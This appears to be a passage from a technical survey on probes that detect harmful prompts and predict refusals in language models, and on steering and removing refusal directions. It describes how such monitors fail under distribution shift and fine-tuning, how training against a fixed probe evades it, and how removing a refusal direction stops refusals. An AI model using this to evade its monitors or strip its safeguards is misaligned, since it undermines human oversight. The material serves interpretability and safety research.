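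Llorente-Saguer compares the difference of means with a method closely related to logistic regression, which applies the logistic curve to the score difference between each harmful and each harmless prompt. The test set mixed familiar and new sources. The learned direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 and the difference of means 0.975, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the learned direction caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the difference of means 70.6%. The two directions were only 9 degrees apart on average.

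The choice of method therefore matters less than the choice of token, labels and threshold. There is good evidence that class means at the last prompt token can predict refusals on new prompts, but Mishra and colleagues don't report how well logistic regression does at that task. SAE probes have been worse than dense probes at detecting harm in data that differs from their training data, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison using actual refusals as labels.

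### Why thresholds move

Suppose that a new style of prompt adds the same vector $v$ to every activation. Every score along the direction $u$ then changes by the same amount:

$$s(h + v) = s(h) + u \cdot v$$

If every score shifts by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the share of prompts above a fixed threshold changes. For example, suppose the two classes' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. A threshold halfway between the means catches 93% of the positives and flags 7% of the negatives. If every score falls by 1.5, the same threshold catches only 50% of the positives. If every score rises by 1.5, it flags 50% of the negatives.

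In tests of real detectors, thresholds set on one kind of prompt have been too high or too low for another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic-regression probes on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts in four models. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another benchmark. The probes also separated safe from unsafe prompts less well regardless of threshold, with AUROC falling from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench.

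Mishra and colleagues found the opposite shift. They set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the detectors flagged about 1%. At the same thresholds, Latent Guard flagged 30% of the harmless reworded prompts, and a probe trained on 2,000 prompts per class flagged 35%. The probe also caught most of the harmful prompts that jailbreak wrappers had got past the model, so a test on harmful prompts alone would make it look very robust.

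Resetting the threshold may not be enough if users send several kinds of unfamiliar prompts. Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold on harmless requests with violent words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The probe, applied at the last instruction token, then flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, but the models refused only about 4% of them.

False alarms matter most when positives are rare. If $\pi$ is the share of positives, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

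$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are positives, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Half would be correct if the false positive rate fell to about 0.9%. If an unfamiliar style of prompt raised the false positive rate from 5% to 35%, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every positive.

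AUROC is a poor guide to performance at these low false positive rates. In their tests on left-out datasets, David and Fomin added a short instruction to each input before reading the activations. For Llama, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936 with an instruction about the input's intent, and to 0.934 with an instruction that had the same answer format but didn't mention intent. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the probe with the intent instruction did much better, while the other did worse than a probe with no added instruction.

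### Detectors after fine-tuning

Developers update models often, and a detector trained on one version may have to work on the next. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

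The AUROC held up although fine-tuning had rotated the difference between the unsafe and safe means by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two classes form equally round clouds, reading them along a direction that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation:

$$d'_{\text{old direction}} = d'_{\text{new direction}}\cos\theta$$

A rotation of 32 degrees keeps 85% of $d'$, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the reasoning models, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

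Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The reasoning models' fine-tuning rotated these by similar amounts, so the rotation is a general effect of that fine-tuning and not a specific change in how the models represent harm.

The thresholds were less stable. At their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

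Llorente-Saguer found one model on which a fixed detector failed. In the chat version of Gemma-3-1B, the harm direction was 73 degrees from the base model's. The base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. A new direction fitted to the chat model had an AUROC of 0.979, so the model's activations still contained the information needed to detect harmful prompts. In the other three model families, the AUROC of the base model's direction stayed within 0.010 of a new one's.

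*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) calls a refusal probe stale when its AUROC falls by at least five points after an update. By that standard, the Gemma detector is stale and none of Tsatsos's probes are. But a probe would not count as stale if an update moved every score past the threshold without changing the ranking.

Activations can move across a probe's boundary when developers use the probe in training. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, researchers fine-tuned models that lacked working refusals, with a harm probe on their outputs as the training signal. With a fixed probe, training moved the activations across the boundary, but the outputs remained largely harmful. Harm was still linearly encoded, but the fixed probe no longer detected it. Retraining the probe during fine-tuning substantially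 reduced harmful answers, and a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

Stability can also be misleading if the aim is to predict refusal. Llorente-Saguer tested versions of the models after others had removed the refusal direction from the weights. Harm detection stayed within 0.003 AUROC of its level in the ordinary chat models. A detector trained on harm labels would therefore keep flagging requests that such a model now answers. After updating a model, researchers need to collect new refusal labels from it as well as set a new threshold.

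### Controls for spurious cues

A word-count classifier is the easiest control to run. It should use the same training and test prompts as the detector, because we learn little from comparing the two only on familiar prompts when both are nearly perfect. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Sentence embeddings are a stricter baseline because they capture meaning as well as vocabulary. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, sentence embeddings closed almost the entire gap between word counts and the best linear probe at the last instruction token.

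In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. This is a real case of the formatting cue in the earlier worked example. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting any direction. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in detecting attacks hidden in the screenshots that computer-using agents read. The researchers compared the probe with a classifier that used four metadata values, and tested the probe on harmless overlays that looked like the attacks. They concluded that surface properties could explain the probe's AUC of 0.998.

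Matched pairs keep a suspected cue the same in both classes. XSTest does this for alarming words by pairing "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Researchers should put both halves of a pair in the same set, either training or test, as Tsatsos did, so that the detector can't exploit words it has already seen. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) pairs each attack with a matching clean version and adds harmless examples that resemble attacks.

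Mishra and colleagues' jailbreak wrappers are a demanding test of this kind. If a detector flags requests at random, its miss rate on wrapped harmful requests and its false-alarm rate on wrapped harmless ones add up to 1. Latent Guard's total, at its published threshold and the last instruction token, was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, had a total of 0.50, so better detection was possible.

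If natural pairs aren't available, researchers can create them. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026), which trains probes to predict refusals, used a language model to rewrite refusable requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. It also kept groups of similar prompts together when splitting the data. Rewriting can balance style, but it leaves differences in topic and may add patterns typical of the rewriting model.

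Testing a detector on prompts from sources not used in training can show whether it relies on cues that researchers didn't think to match between the classes. The test needs new sources for both classes. Otherwise, it can't show whether the detector only needs a new threshold or no longer ranks the two classes correctly. For a refusal detector, the test should also include harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, with AUROC calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Without this, a detector of harm could be mistaken for a detector of refusal.

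A narrower test is to assign the training labels at random, refit the detector and measure it on new prompts that are also labelled at random. The AUROC should be about 0.5, and repeating the process shows how much it varies by chance. A result well above that range suggests a mistake, such as tuning the detector on the test prompts. But a detector that relies entirely on a spurious cue, such as full stops, would still pass, because shuffling breaks the label's link to that cue as well as to refusal.

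*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested whether a probe could still read the content of requests in various encodings. The probe passed a permutation test, which compares the real result with results for shuffled labels, on 14 encodings. Only two of the 14 passed a stricter control, which required the probe to beat its score on text that the model couldn't have decoded.

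## Which detector directions also change what the model does

A detector can predict refusal perfectly by reading a by-product that always accompanies it, so testing on more prompts can't show whether the model uses what the detector reads. Researchers instead change the activations while the model runs and observe what it does. Arditi and colleagues established this approach for refusal in 13 chat models. Removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful instructions, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. But Arditi and colleagues had chosen each direction for these effects, so their results don't show whether a direction chosen for its accuracy as a detector would also have them.

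### What the two tests measure

Steering tests whether shifting the model's activations along a direction is enough to change its behaviour. A removal test deletes the activations' component along that direction to check whether the model was relying on it.

A linear readout like the one in the worst-case theorem shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose the model refuses when $\beta \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. Let $u$ be a detector's direction, with length one, and $s = u \cdot h$ its score. The two interventions change the model's readout by

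$$\text{steering: } a(\beta \cdot u) \qquad \text{removal: } -s(\beta \cdot u)$$

where $a$ is the size of the push. Both changes depend on how well the detector's direction lines up with the model's own readout. But the researcher can make $a$ as large as they like, while the activation fixes $s$.

For example, suppose $\beta = (1, 0)$, the model refuses when the readout exceeds 2, and the detector's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving a harmless request's activation from $(0, 0)$ by 5 units along the detector's direction gives $(3, 4)$. The readout rises to 3, so the model refuses and the direction passes the steering test. A harmful request with the activation $(4, 0)$ has a detector score of 2.4. Removing the component along the detector's direction leaves $(2.56, -1.92)$. The readout falls from 4 to 2.56, which is still above the threshold, so the model still refuses and the direction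 fails the removal test.

If refusal moves activations along $\beta$, the direction the model reads refusal along, then removing a direction with cosine similarity $c$ to $\beta$ removes a fraction $c^2$ of the readout. Kazei's difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so if the model read refusal along one of them, removing the other would remove only 21% of the signal. Steering requires much less alignment with $\beta$, which may be why Joad and colleagues could induce refusals with all 11 of their category directions, although many were about 60 degrees apart.

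A direction can also pass the removal test but fail at steering. If a model refuses only when two signals are both present, removing either signal stops the refusals, but adding one of them to an ordinary request may not cause a refusal.

### How each test can mislead

A large enough push disturbs everything the model does, including refusing. One variant of *EmoRSS*, a steering method meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that express strong emotion, skipped the step that restricts the push to refusal-related features. In Llama-3.1-8B, this variant reduced refusals of harmless requests from 21.4% to 1.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, from 58.4% to 24.1%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Because the model was so damaged, the drop in refusals is weak evidence about what controls refusal.

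There are two common controls. The first is to push the activations equally far along a random direction, which shows how much of the effect any push of that size would produce. The second is to measure how much each push worsens the model's performance on unrelated text, and to compare directions only at strengths where they worsen it equally.

If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use that direction, because it may have other ways to produce the same behaviour. Suppose the model carries two copies of a refusal signal and refuses if either is strong. Removing one copy changes nothing, even though the model uses both. Later layers can also recompute the removed signal from other parts of the activation or from earlier tokens.

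The outcome may also depend on the exact direction and how thoroughly researchers remove it. *EmoRSS* removed a single refusal direction as a baseline, and the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose only from 0% to 3.7%. In Goel and colleagues' tests, removal nearly eliminated the same model's refusals of Reddit posts. The two studies used different requests, but a gap this large suggests that they also used different directions or removed them differently.

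Another problem is that removing a direction sets every score along it to zero, which may not be neutral. If refused requests average −5 and answered ones −8, zero lies beyond the refused group, so removing the direction would push every request towards refusal, even if the model relies on that direction.

### Steering with equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering along the family of covariance-adjusted directions, which approach the difference of means as $\lambda$ grows. To keep the comparison fair, they measured how much each push changed the model's predictions on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences:

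$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_{\text{steered}}$ are the probabilities of the next token without and with the push. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions' steering effects at the same value of $K$.

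For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more probable a true answer was than the most probable false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

The best detectors had $\lambda$ close to $\tau$, the average within-class variance, but the best steering directions had $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, which made them much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

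The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detectors steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. But the detectors were given up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the fixed phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ now had only 22% to 54% of the difference of means' effect.

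They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best directions for steering were nearer the difference of means than the best directions for detection. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means had practically no steering effect. Their rule compares the range of directions within one standard error of the best for steering with the same range for detection, and it allows overlap. The ranges overlapped in four of the 59 cases. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be.

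A simple calculation explains most of the pattern. Suppose behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means $d$. The effect of a direction $w_\lambda$ compared with that of $d$ is then

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } d} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_d}\cos(w_\lambda, d)$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_d$ are the pushes that produce the same side effect. The good detectors had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with $d$, and Sadeghi and Becker could push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. At the lower end of both ranges, a detector's direction would have about a third of the effect. The predicted curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones, but the calculation was too pessimistic for Gemma. At $\lambda = \tau$ it predicted 33% of the difference of means' effect on truthfulness, and the measured figure was 64%.

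The experiment is limited evidence about refusal detectors because its main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, and its directions came from the formula rather than from training a probe. It also tested only steering, so it doesn't show which directions the models rely on.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Another experiment by Sadeghi and Becker tested behavior closer to refusal. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions, six times each, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They then computed a direction from the questions a model answered correctly at least once to those it never answered correctly. The models abstained on most of the second group, so this direction mainly separates abstaining from answering correctly. These abstentions are similar to the refusals in Kazei's data.

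The gap between detecting and steering was smaller on questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next. On these, the best detector's direction had 73% to 100% of the steering effect of the difference-of-means direction. Refusal may resemble this case more than it resembles truthfulness, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison at equal side effects with refusals of harmful requests.

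The difference of means raised abstentions on these questions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. When a model kept giving the same wrong answer, the difference of means raised abstentions by only 2 to 5 points. Steering that works on undecided cases may therefore do little when the model's answer is stable, so testing only on borderline prompts would overstate its effect.

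Sadeghi and Becker also tried using one direction to detect and another to steer. They steered along the difference of means only on questions the detector flagged as ones the model probably couldn't answer. In Qwen, this kept 84% of the useful extra abstentions, on questions where the model's wrong answers varied, and 29% of the unwanted ones, on questions it had answered correctly. In Llama, it kept 65% and 33%, respectively. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about its first answer token kept 90% of the useful abstentions in Llama and 46% of the unwanted ones.

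### Detection and steering scores for 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes trained probes in its comparison, which covers 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, came from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote replies that contained it. Wu and colleagues computed the directions from 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

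Wu and colleagues then steered the models towards each concept while the models answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0. They chose each steering strength using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

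| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means had more than twice the steering score. Detection accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a direction steers. Wu and colleagues also trained another kind of direction both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it. It detected the concept nearly as well as the best detector and steered far better than the difference of means. Asking for the concept in the prompt still steered the model best.

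The comparison also supports the warning about large pushes. For every steering method, a stronger push made the replies follow the instruction less well.

Choosing SAE features by AUROC on the labelled examples, instead of by description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to descriptions that focus on individual words and miss more abstract properties. Yeo and colleagues chose features partly by their effect on the reply, which worked for refusal in their tests. But they measured success differently, so we can't tell from their results whether such features would outperform a difference of means on these 500 concepts.

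Most of these concepts are also easy to spot from vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to the best detectors. Making a model mention a bridge is also a different task from changing whether it refuses, because the model already refuses some requests by itself.

### Steering against over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, similarly object that the benchmark rewards adding a concept even where it has no place in the answer. They instead compared steering methods on over-refusal. Their training data paired harmless requests that sound harmful with two kinds of reply, one that helps and one that refuses. Because these requests appear in both classes, many cues in the prompts cancel out.

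The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of such requests that each model answered. The training prompts and separate test prompts came from PHTest, and OR-Bench is a different source.

| Model | PHTest: difference of means | PHTest: linear probe | OR-Bench: difference of means | OR-Bench: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 10 | 15 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 34 | 38 |
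| Llama-3.2-3B | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 11 | 19 | 15 |

The linear probe did at least as well as the difference of means in the first two models, but the difference of means did better in the other two. The result for the 500 concepts was quite different. The training data may be one reason. If the two classes differ in little besides refusal, a probe has less unrelated variation to correct for, so its direction should stay closer to the difference of means.

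Goyal and Daumé didn't compare the directions at equal levels of side effects, so some of the differences may come from steering strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's larger gain came with a larger fall in the share of safe replies to harmful requests, 10 percentage points compared with 4. Steering also generally made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The comparison leaves out nonlinear probes, which Kirch and colleagues found to change behaviour more than linear ones.

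*EmoRSS* used a logistic-regression direction fitted to requests that the models had actually refused or answered. It tested the whole direction, then only the part that a small set of SAE features could express, choosing the features most similar to the direction. The controls were a random direction and a random set of features. The table shows how each push changed the share of harmless requests refused, in percentage points.

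| Push | Llama-3.1-8B: towards refusal | Llama-3.1-8B: away | Qwen3-8B: towards refusal | Qwen3-8B: away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | +6.8 | −10.9 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Random direction | −1.6 | −5.7 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Part in chosen SAE features | +15.6 | −13.3 | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Part in random SAE features | +0.5 | −5.7 | +3.1 | +1.5 |

In Llama, the probe direction changed refusals more than a random direction did. In Qwen, it had exactly the same effect on complete replies as the random direction. The test used about 128 harmless requests, so a difference of 2.6 percentage points is around three requests, and a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Even in Qwen, the probe direction changed the odds of a refusal at the first token somewhat more than the random direction did.

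The restricted direction worked better in both models. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between a filter and a pattern may explain why. Part of a filter only cancels unrelated variation, so pushing activations along the filter wastes some of the push. SAE features describe ways activations actually vary, so restricting the direction to them may bring it closer to the pattern. The paper doesn't test this explanation, for example by comparing the restricted direction with a difference of means.

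The complete method uses the probe to choose the features, measures how much emotional wording changes them on average, and reverses that change instead of pushing along the probe direction. This reduced refusals of harmless emotional requests from 21.4% to 7.3% in Llama and from 22.9% to 7.3% in Qwen. The share of harmful requests answered stayed at 0% in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen. A single refusal direction at a matched strength reduced Llama's refusals of harmless requests only to 17.2%. A direction that steers weakly can therefore still help researchers choose which features to change.

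### Removal tests that disagree

The word "removal" covers two different tests. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 forum post, uses it for testing whether a new classifier can still detect a concept after researchers remove a direction. The concept was how pleasant a described situation is, and the model was Llama-2-7B-chat.

Logistic regression was the best detector, at about 83% accuracy, but steered markedly worse than the other methods in later layers. The post attributes this to spurious correlations. However, a probe that cancels unrelated variation would produce the same result without relying on spurious correlations, so the steering result is consistent with both explanations.

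Removing the logistic-regression direction made no noticeable difference to a new classifier's accuracy. Removing the difference of means brought accuracy close to chance, as expected from the worst-case theorem. Once the class means coincide, no linear function of the activations can beat a constant guess on the data used to compute the means. Accuracy on new data stayed slightly above chance because the estimated means weren't exact. Removing a different direction leaves a gap between the means. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.46 with the difference of means, as in Kazei's data, 89% of the gap remains.

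These results concern the information in the activations, and the model may not use that information. An independent experiment posted on a forum in 2026 measured the effect of removal on behaviour, for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The author reports that every direction could steer the model, with larger pushes having larger effects. The removal tests were much less uniform:

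| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | passed | passed |
| Gemma-2, refusal | failed | passed |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | failed | failed at three of four checkpoints |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | passed | failed |

For refusal, the difference of means passed in one of the three models and logistic regression in two. For sycophancy, the order reversed.

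The author's explanation is that a difference of means can consist mostly of an unrelated difference between the classes, such as formality or sentence length. Removing the direction then deletes that difference and leaves most of the refusal signal. To check for this, the author found the direction in which activations vary most within each class, removed it, and recomputed the difference of means. A low cosine similarity between the original and recomputed directions means that the original lay mostly along the removed direction.

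If the correction only removes the component along the dominant direction, a cosine similarity of $c$ between the original and recomputed directions implies that this component made up a share $1 - c^2$ of the original's squared length. That share is about 99% for Mistral (reported similarity 0.12), 71% for Gemma-2 (0.54) and at most 15% for refusal in Llama-3 (at least 0.92). In Gemma-2, removing the original direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the recomputed one lowered it by 17.

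The author proposes using the original difference of means if the cosine similarity is at least 0.80 and the recomputed one otherwise. This rule sorted all 22 of the experiment's results correctly, but the author chose the cutoff from those same results, which had no similarities between 0.55 and 0.92. Almost any cutoff in that gap would have sorted them equally well, so the perfect score isn't evidence that the rule works on new models. The author acknowledges that the cutoff may not carry over to other behaviours.

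The write-up is also inconsistent. It reports a held-out AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its table gives 0.49 for Mistral's difference of means. A direction with an AUROC of 0.49 doesn't detect refusal, so its failure in the removal test isn't surprising. Gemma-2 is then the only case where a difference of means detected refusal but failed the removal test. The study has not been peer-reviewed and covers only two behaviours.

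The explanation also has a theoretical gap. According to the post, the difference of means is the best detector when both classes have the same covariance, but in general the Fisher discriminant does better unless activations also vary equally in all directions. A dominant direction may also carry part of the refusal signal, for instance if some refusals are much stronger than others. Removing that direction would then discard that part of the signal.

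Even so, the result for Gemma-2 has some independent support. Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference of means in Gemma-3-12B contains a large component that is no use for detecting or steering truthfulness or sentiment. Both findings would make sense if Gemma activations have very large values along a few directions, and those values differ slightly between almost any two sets of prompts.
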